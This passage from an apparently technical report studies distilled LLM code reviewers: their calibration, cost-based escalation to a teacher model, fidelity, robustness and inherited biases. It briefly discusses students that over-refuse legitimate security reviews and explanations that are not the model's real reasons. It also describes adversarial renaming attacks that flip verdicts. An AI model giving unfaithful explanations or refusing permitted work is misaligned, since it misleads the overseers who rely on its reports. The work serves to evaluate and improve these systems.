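*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of teacher and student. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, and the student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. Both models included a confidence level with each answer.

| Test | Accuracy, teacher / student | ECE, teacher / student | AUROC, teacher / student |
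|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.7% / 62.6% | 0.082 / 0.217 | 0.793 / 0.798 |
| SuperGPQA (science) | 60.3% / 48.1% | 0.160 / 0.352 | 0.657 / 0.659 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 68.0% / 65.7% | 0.136 / 0.240 | 0.942 / 0.813 |
| LiveBench (reasoning) | 89.3% / 73.3% | 0.081 / 0.152 | 0.908 / 0.777 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 29.7% / 7.3% | 0.324 / 0.702 | 0.705 / 0.611 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 53.5% / 36.3% | 0.299 / 0.483 | 0.767 / 0.769 |

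The student overstated its confidence more than the teacher did on all six tests, with an ECE 1.6 to 2.6 times the teacher's. On three tests, it ranked its own answers about as well as the teacher did, as measured by AUROC, so rescaling its confidence might be enough there. Its AUROC was clearly lower than the teacher's on the other three.

The mathematics result is the most worrying for a company that checks only accuracy. The student's accuracy was within 2.3 percentage points of its teacher's, but its AUROC was 0.81, compared with the teacher's 0.94. The models attempted only 60 problems, five times each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

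Distillation didn't cause all of these gaps. The Qwen model was badly calibrated before it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with an ECE of 0.752 in mathematics and 0.411 on GPQA-Diamond, and distillation lowered both. On SimpleQA, distillation raised the ECE from 0.623 to 0.702. Across the two factual tests, a comparable Qwen model without this training declined to answer 2,492 questions, while the student declined only 76 and the teacher 81. The student seems to have learned to answer about as often as the teacher without gaining all of the teacher's knowledge. A code reviewer trained in the same way might give a verdict on changes that it should escalate.

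Other developers trained the same student further with reinforcement learning on mathematics, which lowered its ECE on all six tests. The resulting model, Skywork-32B, had an ECE of 0.074 on LiveBench, slightly better than the teacher's.

A student may also sound surer than its teacher. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with a student of eight billion parameters. The student performed worse, but its wording was more decisive and its internal certainty, measured from token probabilities, was higher. Its wording matched its internal certainty about as well as the teacher's did on one test (0.766 against 0.769) and better on the other (0.785 against 0.736). A model that is wrong but both certain and decisive still scores well on this measure, so a good score is no reason to trust the student's verdicts.

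### When the teacher knows more than the student

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own writing, can raise the student's confidence for another reason. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a version where the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a worked solution. If the teacher is right 98% of the time with the solution and the student is right 60% of the time without it, a student that copies the teacher's stated confidence will claim to be 98% sure.

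Larger teachers can cause the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had the correct answers when it corrected Sentinel, and a teacher that searches the repository has more evidence than a student that sees only the diff. In both cases the teacher's confidence is the wrong target for the student.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on tool-use tasks rose from 0.971 to 0.996, which left almost no room to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. Expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed, from 0.324 to 0.321, so a team that tracked only ECE would have missed the problem.

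This ranking score fell in two of the four comparisons that used the same training method and rose in the other two, so the loss isn't inevitable. In all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, average confidence rose with on-policy distillation, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two shrank. Their claim that on-policy distillation makes overconfidence worse is therefore broader than their figures support.

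### Teaching the student its own success rate

*The Illusion of Certainty* proposes training the student on the teacher's reasoning but replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. To measure that rate, the student attempts each training question several times (eight were enough) and a program checks the answers. After this training, Qwen3-8B was 69.9% confident on average and 70.6% accurate on the tool-use tasks. Its ECE was still 0.228, because it was too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others. But its ranking score rose to 0.555, so its confidence became much more useful for deciding which cases to escalate.

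Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be right from its internal state just before it answered. They had the model answer factual questions, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and trained the base model on the edited answers. In one example, the model wrongly named York as the first British city of culture, with 85% confidence. The probe's estimate was 66%, so they kept the wrong answer in the training text but changed the confidence to 66%.

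This cut the ECE of Qwen3-14B from 0.178 to 0.024 on questions like those in its training data, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on questions from other sources. Training on the same kind of text without changing the numbers left it nearly as miscalibrated as before.

The two studies disagree about the best label. Xi and colleagues also tried the model's success rate as the label and got a less well calibrated student than with the probe. But both methods use a label that describes the student's own chance of being right, not the teacher's confidence. A code review team could get success rates by running its student several times on changes with confirmed faults. It could also train a probe, since it has full access to its own student.

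The probe was much better at identifying which questions the model could answer than at picking the right answer to a given question, where its AUROC was only 0.65. A similar probe in a code reviewer might therefore help choose which changes to escalate, but be less useful for choosing between two explanations of the same bug.

The student could also predict how the teacher would score its work. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, used 160 examples to train a small model to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give its own answers. A student reviewer could escalate the reviews for which it predicts low scores. However, if the teacher would miss a fault too, even a perfect prediction of its score would give the student no reason to escalate.

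### Correcting the confidence after training

A team can also leave the student alone and rescale its confidence, using a set of cases with confirmed answers. Temperature scaling turns a confidence s into

σ(log(s / (1 − s)) / T)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the team chooses the T that best fits the confirmed cases. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Platt scaling replaces the division by T with two adjustable numbers, one that multiplies and one that adds, so it can also shift all the scores up or down.

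Quantile matching does the same for grades. If a grade of 4 is at the 60th percentile of a judge's grades, and the 60th percentile of people's grades is 3, the judge's 4 becomes a 3. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared quantile matching with many other methods on LLM judges that grade text from 1 to 5. It measured each judge's average distance from human grades and how far the smaller judges were behind two large ones, GPT-5 and Kimi K3.

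Averaged over all the methods, recalibration closed 63.7% to 83.9% of the gap to GPT-5 for two medium-sized judges, and 34.5% to 45.5% for three of the four small judges. For the fourth, Qwen3.5-2b, the gap widened from 0.082 to 0.197. Up to 20% of its outputs were unreadable, which may partly explain this. Recalibration may also have helped GPT-5 more than it helped Qwen3.5-2b.

Most of these judges were general-purpose models not distilled for the task, so a distilled reviewer might gain more or less from recalibration. Recalibration left the correlation between the judges' ranking and people's unchanged at 0.494. It would therefore help a company that hides findings below a certain severity, but not one that wants a better order of cases to escalate. It also takes little labelled data to try. With 200 labelled examples, the error was typically only 5% to 6% above the lowest level reached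 with any amount of data.

A correction that works on one kind of task may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, including mathematics, summaries and code. They fitted corrections in one area and tested them in another. In their main set of 448 transfers, Platt scaling made the Brier score worse 34% of the time and temperature scaling made it worse 13% of the time. Temperature scaling with 16 labelled cases from the new area made it worse 9% of the time. Each area had only 40 items, so the individual results are noisy, but the advantage of having a few labels from the new area also appeared when a different model wrote the answers.

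No method can guarantee accurate probabilities in a new area without some labels from it. Suppose the changes in two repositories look identical to the student, but 25% are faulty in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, any method must give the same probability for both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. A company that adds a new repository should therefore check a few dozen verdicts there before it relies on an old correction.

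A better Brier score can also lead to worse decisions. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, a judge accepted an answer if its confidence was at least 0.5. Platt scaling lowered many scores below that threshold, so the judge accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and the average loss from its decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A team that rescales its student's confidence should then choose a new escalation threshold.

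### What escalation costs and recovers

If e is the share of cases that the student escalates, the average review costs

cS + e × cT

This gives the earlier figure of $0.06 when the $0.02 student escalates a fifth of its cases to the $0.20 teacher. At these prices, escalation is cheaper than using the teacher for every case if e is below 90%.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the student finds 35 of the faults and misses 15. It passes a fifth of the changes to the teacher, which finds 80% of the faults in the changes it reviews. If the student tends to be less confident when it is wrong, that fifth might contain 10 of the 15 missed faults, and the teacher would find 8 of them. If the student's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the fifth would contain about 3 missed faults, and the teacher would find 2 or 3.

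| Method | Faults found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 35 | $20 |
| Student, with uninformative escalation | about 37 | $60 |
| Student, with informative escalation | 43 | $60 |
| Teacher alone | 40 | $200 |

Spending the extra $40 catches eight more faults in one case and two or three more in the other. Escalation even finds more faults than the teacher alone, because the company keeps those that the student found and the teacher would have missed. But this estimate is optimistic, because a fault that the student misses is probably harder than average for the teacher too. If the teacher found only half of the escalated misses, the total would be 40 faults.

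The other five misses are changes that the student approved with high confidence. They never reach the teacher, so even a perfect teacher could raise the total only to 45. Escalating more cases helps only if it includes these five, and if the student is certain about every case, its confidence can't be used to find them.

When a student misses a fault, it reports no finding, so there is no confidence score for that fault that could trigger escalation. OpenAI's format also includes a confidence score for the verdict on the whole change, which a company can use instead if the student has learned to produce it as well as the findings.

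The simplest rule is to escalate a fixed share of cases, starting with those the student is least confident about. Huang and colleagues, whose study of fine-tuned judges comes up in the next section, sent the least confident half to GPT-4. This rule only requires confidence scores that rank the cases well. It keeps the bill predictable, but it escalates the same share of cases in an easy week as in a hard one.

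A rule based on costs needs good calibration too. If a passed change has a probability q of containing a fault, a missed fault costs M and the teacher finds 80% of them, escalation is worthwhile when

q × 0.8 × M > cT

This ignores the teacher's false alarms. With a $20 teacher and a missed fault that costs $1,000, the threshold is 2.5%. A student that estimates a 1% chance of a fault when the true chance is 4% will keep a change it should escalate. With the $0.20 teacher and a missed fault that costs $36, the threshold is 0.7%. In the example, at least 1.5% of the changes the student passes are faulty, so at those costs the company should send all of them to the teacher.

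### Escalation with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the thresholds in a way that limits the error rate. Their LLM judges pick the better of two texts. A cheap judge goes first and answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge, and if the last judge is also unsure, nobody answers. For a permitted error rate α, the method guarantees that

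P(judge agrees with people | judge answers) ≥ 1 − α

with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

To find the threshold, the researchers collect about 500 cases with human answers. They start with a very high threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. They repeat this with lower thresholds until the limit exceeds α. For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 8 of 100 cases, the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 13%, which is acceptable if α is 15% but not if it is 10%. Each later judge gets its own threshold, based on the cases that earlier judges passed to it, and the researchers divide δ equally among the judges.

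On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to answer every case. The cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 random trials, with GPT-4 making 17.5% of the judgements. But the cascade answered only 63.2% of the cases, and people would have to judge the rest or leave them unjudged.

The saving also depends on how the judges estimate their confidence. Jung and colleagues prompt each judge several times with examples from different human annotators and average the results. This greatly improved the small judges' calibration. On one dataset, Mistral-7B's expected calibration error fell from 0.374 to 0.075, and its AUROC rose from 0.457, worse than guessing, to 0.632. But with five prompts per judge, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as a single GPT-4 call. With one prompt it cost 0.66 times as much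 and still answered 60.9% of the cases, so the extra prompts added little.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases come from the same source as the later ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by having the judges compare texts from models absent from the labelled set. The cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time but answered fewer cases (55.4% at the 85% target). A new repository or programming language could be a bigger change, and Afrin and Shihab's results are a reason to collect new labels for it.

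*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that certified methods give valid but uninformative results when the underlying model is poor. For a weak student reviewer, this would mean passing almost every case to the teacher.

In code review, the guarantee should instead limit the share of faulty changes among those the student passes. Faults are rare, so a student that approves every change could meet a 90% target without escalating anything. To show with 90% confidence that less than 1% of passed changes are faulty, people would have to check at least 230 of them, chosen at random, and find no faults. If they find one, they will need a larger sample.

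## Does the student keep the teacher's judgement?

A student with the teacher's score may still lack some of the teacher's abilities. Wang, who named the retention assumption, gives a short argument for this. Let T be the teacher, S the student, m the main score (such as recall) and c another ability (such as following a new rule). Then

m(S) ≈ m(T) does not imply c(S) ≈ c(T)

Training doesn't close this gap. It makes the student resemble the teacher only in what the engineers recorded, such as the text of the reviews, and only on the changes they collected. Outside those limits the student may do anything. Wang calls the resulting difference an off-metric loss:

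Δ_c = the average of d(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x)) over the cases x in D_c

Here D_c is a set of cases that require ability c, φ_c is what the testers observe, and d measures how far apart two observations are. For rule-following, D_c could be 100 changes that each break a rule absent from the training data. If the teacher reports 95 of the violations and the student reports 60, the two models differ on at least 35 changes, so Δ_c is at least 0.35.

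For an example in which the scores are equal, suppose 50 changes contain a fault, and the teacher and the student each find 40.

| Type of fault | Total | Teacher finds | Student finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bug within one file | 30 | 22 | 30 |
| Fault that spans several files | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Violation of the team's own rules | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 40 | 40 |

The teacher and the student both have a recall of 0.80, but the student misses at least eight faults that the teacher found. If the company's tests already catch most of the familiar bugs, the student is a poor replacement.

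Wang lists nine kinds of loss. The examples here translate them into code review.

| What the student may lose | Example |
|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities | It gives a fault a probability of 0.51 where the teacher gave 0.99 |
| Internal representations | It relies on variable names where the teacher follows the data |
| Range of ability | It reviews Python well and a rarer language badly |
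| Privacy | It repeats a password from a training example |
| Calibration and abstention | It reports a guess that the teacher would have withheld |
| Process | It can't recover from a bad search |
| Grounding | It cites a line that doesn't support the finding |
| Safety boundaries | It refuses to review a legitimate security test |
| Rare cases | It stops reporting uncommon types of fault |

Wang's paper supports its argument with other people's studies, most of which are not about code. It makes a good case that each kind of loss can happen, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely any of them is in an AI reviewer.

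*Paritok-4B* (2026) gives a clear example of the last kind, from a model that shortens the text a coding agent has to read. The student was good at reproducing its teacher's decisions to keep a passage, but it failed to discard about three-quarters of the passages that the teacher discarded entirely. In code review, reporting a serious fault is often the less common decision, so a student could miss serious faults in the same way.

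### How often students and teachers disagree

Fidelity is how closely a student matches its teacher case by case. When the answer is yes or no, the two disagree only if one is right and the other wrong. If the teacher is wrong on a share e_T of the cases and the student on e_S, the share d on which they disagree lies within these limits:

|e_T − e_S| ≤ d ≤ e_T + e_S

If their errors are unrelated,

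d = e_T × (1 − e_S) + e_S × (1 − e_T)

Equal scores are weak evidence that the student makes the same judgements as the teacher, unless both scores are high. Two models that are each wrong 40% of the time might agree on every case or disagree on 80% of them, and would disagree on 48% if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree on at most 10%.

Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, measured fidelity in code models that are tiny by current standards. The teachers were CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters, and GraphCodeBERT. Three distillation methods, Compressor, AVATAR and MORPH, produced even smaller students. Compressor reduced CodeBERT from 476 megabytes to 3. The models judged whether a C function contained a vulnerability and, in a separate task, whether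 two pieces of code did the same thing (clone detection).

On vulnerabilities, the teachers were right about 61% of the time, and every student's accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of its teacher's. Yet the students disagreed with their teachers on 29% to 36% of the functions. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 48%, so the students had learned something specific to their teachers but did not closely reproduce their judgements.

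Disagreement was much lower in clone detection, at 3% to 7%. Much of the difference is because the task was easier, with every model right at least 93% of the time. The AVATAR students disagreed with their teachers on up to 7% of the pairs, compared with about 10% expected if student and teacher errors were unrelated.

Awal and colleagues' most quoted result, discrepancies of up to 62%, comes from a stricter test. They took the functions on which a teacher was at least 90% confident and checked whether the student gave the same verdict with at least 90% confidence. In the vulnerability task, GraphCodeBERT's AVATAR student failed on 62% of these functions, its Compressor student on 43% and its MORPH student on 49%. CodeBERT never reached 90% confidence in that task, so the vulnerability results come from GraphCodeBERT alone. In clone detection, the failure rate was 3% or 4%.

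The 62% comes from a test on the original functions, although Wang cites it as if it described behaviour on rewritten code. The test also counts two different outcomes as failures. In one example from the study, the teacher gave a vulnerable function a probability of 0.99 and the student gave it 0.51, so the student was still right but much less confident. In another, the teacher gave 0.93 and the student 0.12, so the student missed the vulnerability. A company that uses just the verdict would care only about the second case. Lower confidence may sometimes be an improvement, since a teacher that is right 61% of the time is probably overconfident in some of its answers.

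### Applying new criteria

The best evidence on new criteria comes from LLM judges that grade text. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained one of the early distilled judges. They collected 100,000 training questions, along with pairs of answers generated by 11 open models, and paid about $4,000 for GPT-4 to score the answers and explain its scores. They then trained students with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to reproduce the scores and explanations.

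On JudgeLM's own test questions, the largest student agreed with its teacher, GPT-4, 89% of the time. JudgeLM also used a test from another project, PandaLM, in which people had chosen the better of two answers. About half of that test's questions came from categories missing from JudgeLM's training data. The largest student agreed with people 75.2% of the time and GPT-4 only 66.5%, so the student apparently surpassed its teacher on partly unfamiliar questions.

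The student's lead over GPT-4 depended on how GPT-4 was set up. Zhu and colleagues took GPT-4's score from the earlier PandaLM paper. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later version of GPT-4 scored 75.8% on the same test, slightly above the student. In another of Zhu and colleagues' tests, on answers about images, the student scored 91.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.7%, but GPT-4 reached 95.6% when its instructions included seven worked examples.

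Huang and colleagues ran four small judges, including the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM, on each other's tests. According to the study, three of the judges had learned from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and the fourth, Auto-J, from human labels. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both. The last column covers a test on multi-turn conversations, which none of the judges had trained for.

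| Judge | JudgeLM test (accuracy) | PandaLM test (accuracy) | Prometheus test (correlation) | Conversations (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 at grading single answers but did very badly at comparing two. The format was part of the problem, because Prometheus's accuracy on the JudgeLM test rose from 24.6% to 54.2% when it graded each answer separately and a program compared the grades. Auto-J, which was trained on both tasks, did best on the other judges' tests and even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. This suggests that a team can preserve some flexibility by varying the tasks in the training data.

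The judges did worst on pairs where the wrong answer looked better, for example by being longer or more fluent. On four sets of such pairs they were right 17% to 47% of the time, worse than guessing, while GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time. They had apparently learned that the more polished answer is usually the better one. A student reviewer could similarly learn to treat tidy, well-commented code as correct.

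Huang and colleagues also tested whether the judges could apply new criteria. They asked Auto-J and Prometheus to look for one thing, such as factual errors, and compared the results with those from the judges' usual instructions. On questions with possible factual errors, the specific instructions slightly lowered accuracy, from 59.6% to 58.3% for Auto-J and from 48.9% to 47.9% for Prometheus. The researchers concluded that both had lost the ability to follow instructions. But on a safety test, the specific instructions raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it could still apply a new criterion sometimes.

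Huang and colleagues then tried replacing the written judgement with a simple classifier. On JudgeLM's data, a model that wrote its judgement was right 82.4% of the time, and a version that output only a label was right 82.2% of the time. DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that can't write, reached 81.3%. The three also agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4. Huang and colleagues therefore describe fine-tuned judges as classifiers tied to their training task. Their results fit that description well on familiar questions, but similar scores can't prove that the three models work the same way, for the reason Wang gives.

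Training may not be the only cause of the judges' rigidity, because they were built on models from 2023 that already followed instructions poorly. Before training, the 13-billion-parameter model behind JudgeLM failed to produce a usable pair of scores for 77% of the questions.

A student can also do worse when it is given a kind of information that its training examples lacked. When Zhu and colleagues trained a judge without reference answers and then gave it references, its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 75.9% to 73.1%. Training on a mix of examples with and without references raised agreement to 80.4% when references were given. A code review team could likewise include its written rules in some training examples and leave them out of others.

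### Judges that reason first

Newer judges start from models that already reason well. In *SRR-Judge*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to train QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, to judge an AI agent's web searches. The trained model rates each step from 1 to 5 for clarity, logical structure, suitability of the search query and coverage of the question. In one example, an agent looking for an artist listed famous poets almost at random. SRR-Judge gave the step 3 out of 5 and suggested searching for the most distinctive clue, a poet who had studied engineering.

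The teacher rated every step five times, and the majority rating became the label. The researchers then dropped searches whose average rating conflicted with the outcome, such as a highly rated search that ended in a wrong answer. On 3,736 new searches, the student's average ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with whether the final answer was right, higher than for any other judge tested, including its teacher.

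The student probably owes some of that lead to the filter, which selected examples whose ratings matched outcomes, because the test measured the same match. Filtering by outcomes is a legitimate way to correct a teacher, and a code review team could use later bug fixes for the same purpose. But SRR-Judge was trained and tested on the same four criteria, so the result doesn't show that it could apply a fifth. The judges that Hong and colleagues trained to select their own criteria have a similar limitation, because selecting a criterion is different from applying one that a user supplies.

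The most informative measure of a code reviewer would be how much it gains from a new rule. OpenAI's full-size reviewer gained about 40 percentage points from the team's written rules. If the same rules raised a student from 55% to 65%, it would have kept only a quarter of that gain, even if it matched the teacher on ordinary bugs.

Escalation recovers part of the accuracy that small judges lose. When JudgeLM-7B passed the half of its cases it was least confident about to GPT-4, average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. On the unfamiliar safety test, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 96.4%. The student therefore often had low confidence on unfamiliar cases that it couldn't judge correctly.

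### Ignoring harmless changes

A good reviewer gives the same verdict after someone renames a local variable. Awal and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment from the one that produced the 62%. They used three programs that rename variables and other identifiers without changing the code's behaviour. Each program starts with code the model has judged correctly and keeps trying new names until the verdict flips or it runs out of attempts. One allows up to 100 rounds with 30 candidate names in each. The attack success rate is the share of correct verdicts that flip.

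Attacks flipped the students' verdicts more often than their teachers' in most comparisons. Awal and colleagues report that a student's performance dropped by up to 285% more than its teacher's. The figure probably comes from CodeBERT's AVATAR student in clone detection, for which they describe a drop about three times greater under an attack called ALERT. With a 285% greater drop, an attack that flipped 10 of every 100 correct verdicts from a teacher would flip 38.5 from its student.

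The maximum gap between student and teacher is not typical. In clone detection, the MORPH student held up better than its teacher against two of the attacks, and the AVATAR student did so against one. The differences were also relatively small for GraphCodeBERT on the vulnerability task, which is closer to code review. A fourth attack, which isn't limited to renaming, produced a similar overall pattern.

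These attacks look for the worst case, but ordinary developers don't keep renaming variables to fool a reviewer. In *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, Panichella tested milder changes, such as replacing parameter names with synonyms. Distilled models were 440% more likely than their teachers to misjudge code clones because of these changes. How much this matters depends on how often the teacher fails. A 440% increase would turn one error in 1,000 into about five, which few people would notice, but it would turn one in 20 into about five in 20.

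Panichella's remedy, MORPH, trains the student on the teacher's outputs for rewritten code as well as for the original. According to Awal and colleagues, earlier tests found MORPH students up to 73% more robust than AVATAR students. But under the repeated attacks, GraphCodeBERT's MORPH student was easier to fool than its AVATAR student when detecting vulnerabilities. Training on one kind of harmless change may therefore give little protection against someone who searches for others. Another method, PIONEER, selected students partly by their resistance to ALERT, with a reported 87.5% gain in robustness and a 1.7% loss of accuracy. Awal, Rochan and Roy's *MoEKD* also aims to make students more robust, by training them on the outputs of several expert models instead of one.

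A team that trains a student on renamed code should include both harmless and harmful renamings, with different verdicts. Renaming a local variable is harmless, but renaming a notification in OpenAI's Codex repository would have broken Codex Cloud. A student that learned to ignore every name would miss that fault.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A student can also reproduce the teacher's explanations without relying on them. For example, it might report the renamed notification and explain that Codex Cloud still listens for the old name. Even if that is true, the explanation is faithful only if that fact led the student to its verdict. A student that had merely learned to flag renamed notifications could write the same explanation.

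The testers could tell the difference by showing the student the same diff in a copy of the repository where nothing uses the old name. If the verdict depended on Codex Cloud using that name, the finding should disappear. If the student still reports a fault, or makes up another product that uses the name, the explanation was not the reason for the verdict.

Ordinary imitation doesn't teach a student to explain its own reasoning faithfully, because it earns the same reward for the right words however it arrives at them. The teacher's explanation may not be faithful either, so the student might copy reasons the teacher never used. Wang cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal how it reached its answer.

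In JudgeLM, the explanation can't have caused the score, because the model writes the score first. Zhu and colleagues chose this order so that users could skip the explanations, which cut the time for 5,000 judgements on one GPU from 6 hours 40 minutes to 24 minutes. They also trained a version that wrote the explanation first. This changed the verdicts but didn't make them more accurate, as agreement with GPT-4 was almost the same (75.5%, against 75.9% for the score-first judge). When they swapped the order of the two answers, the score-first judge's inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer in 19.8% of all cases and the second in 6.7%, compared with 15.1% and 10.6% for the explanation-first judge.

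Reasoning was more useful to MelcotCR, the reviewer that learned from rewritten human comments. MelcotCR did better when a prompt made it trace the code first. This is evidence that the written reasoning helped, but helpful reasoning may still leave out the feature that decided the verdict.

Reviewers that search a repository can also be compared with their teachers by the steps they take. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter coding agent trained on its work. The student used every kind of action the teacher used, but its choices were less varied. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool signatures, a measure of how a model uses its tools, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure more closely might improve success, but a difference of 1.1 percentage points is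 weak support for that.

*Distilled Circuits* examined the small language model GPT-2 and its distilled version, DistilGPT2, and found that a student can reorganise, compress or discard the teacher's internal components. A student and its teacher can therefore produce similar outputs through different calculations. A smaller model has to do some things differently, but these differences make the student's behaviour on unfamiliar code harder to predict from the teacher's.

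How much faithfulness matters depends on what developers do with the explanation. If a finding points to a real listener in Codex Cloud, a developer can check it and fix the bug whether or not the student used that fact to reach the finding. An approval is harder to check because it may come without an explanation. Faithfulness matters most when a company uses good explanations as evidence that the student's approvals will also be right.

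### The case for a narrower student

Many faults follow familiar patterns, such as the security faults that most models caught in Kumar and colleagues' test, and a company may need a small reviewer only to recognise them. A company that reviews the same few repositories every day, with rules that seldom change, might never use the flexibility that its student lost. Huang and colleagues accept that such specialised judges are useful for familiar cases, and Wang agrees that the main score may be enough for a narrow, stable and low-risk task. Distillation can also be better than the realistic alternative of training on labels alone, as it was for the small code models that Wang and colleagues tested.

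A narrow student can also be better than its teacher at the one job it does. Suppose the teacher rates 100 similar faults, all of them major, but calls 30 of them minor at random. A student that learns to always give the more likely rating will be right about all 100, even though it agrees with the teacher on only 70. A similar effect may have helped JudgeLM-33B, which gave the same verdict 91.4% of the time when the two answers were swapped, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4, although its training also included swapped examples to encourage this consistency.

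Perfect fidelity would be a bad goal, because a perfect copy repeats all the teacher's mistakes. Wang's measure Δ_c doesn't distinguish corrections from new errors unless the testers also know the right answers. Wang therefore proposes sorting the differences. Missing a fault that spans several files is a harmful loss, while being unable to review a language the company doesn't use is an acceptable one. If the teacher comments on every typo and the company has trained the student not to, the difference is intended. Wang suggests declaring the remaining differences, which nobody has measured, in a Distillation Loss Statement.

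This is a strong case for using a student on familiar work, but a weaker one for replacing the teacher completely. The old training data contains no pattern for a new rule, and a student can correct the teacher's random errors only if the training examples are right on balance. The small judges' results on misleadingly polished answers also show that a learned pattern can do worse than guessing when circumstances change. SWE-check, which had no teacher, also trailed a frontier model by much more on private code than on code similar to its training data. The risk is much smaller for a company with one stable repository than for one that adds new products and rules every month.

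None of these studies compared a modern distilled code reviewer with its teacher on rules absent from the training data, measured whether the two rank faults by severity in the same way, or changed the fact behind a reviewer's explanation to see whether its verdict changed too. Awal and colleagues tested harmless changes only on small models that output a label, and their distillation methods don't apply directly to models that write comments. A company would have to run these tests on its own student before assuming that the student had kept the teacher's judgement.

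## Which of the teacher's faults does the student inherit?

A student trained on a teacher's reviews can inherit the teacher's mistakes as well as its skill. It may learn the teacher's wrong answers or its preferences in style and length. It can also acquire traits that aren't mentioned in the training data. Most of the evidence on preferences and hidden traits comes from models that write or judge text, so it applies to code review only by analogy.

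### Wrong answers

A student can average out its teacher's random mistakes, but it learns the consistent ones. Suppose the training set has 100 changes that leave a file open after an error, and the teacher approves all of them. The student learns to approve such changes, and more training makes it more confident. Because it agrees with the teacher on these changes, a test that scores it against the teacher's reviews won't reveal the problem.

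The student inherits false alarms in the same way. If the teacher always flags a missing check that the programming language makes unnecessary, the student will too.

### Style and length

A student trained by imitation also inherits the teacher's style. If the teacher writes 150 words about every unused variable, the student will too. Developers will notice this quickly, and the team can fix it by shortening the training examples.

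A preference is harder to notice when it affects how a model judges other work. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM judges favour students that learned from them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained one student on each set of answers. The three teachers then compared the students' answers to new questions.

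For each student, the leakage score compares the win rate its own teacher gives it with the average of the win rates from both judges:

leakage = (own teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

The researchers average this over the two students. If each teacher prefers its own student 62% of the time and the other teacher prefers that student 38% of the time, the score is (62 − 50) / 50 = 24%. They found about this score for GPT-4o and Gemini with students built on Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o and Llama, however, showed almost no leakage.

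The score also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data writer had learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The preference therefore extended to students of the judges' students. The drop in the last row may, however, be due to its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They are weaker models, and a judge that picked winners at random would score zero.

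Much of the bias came from surface features. The GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed instead. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on programming and writing.

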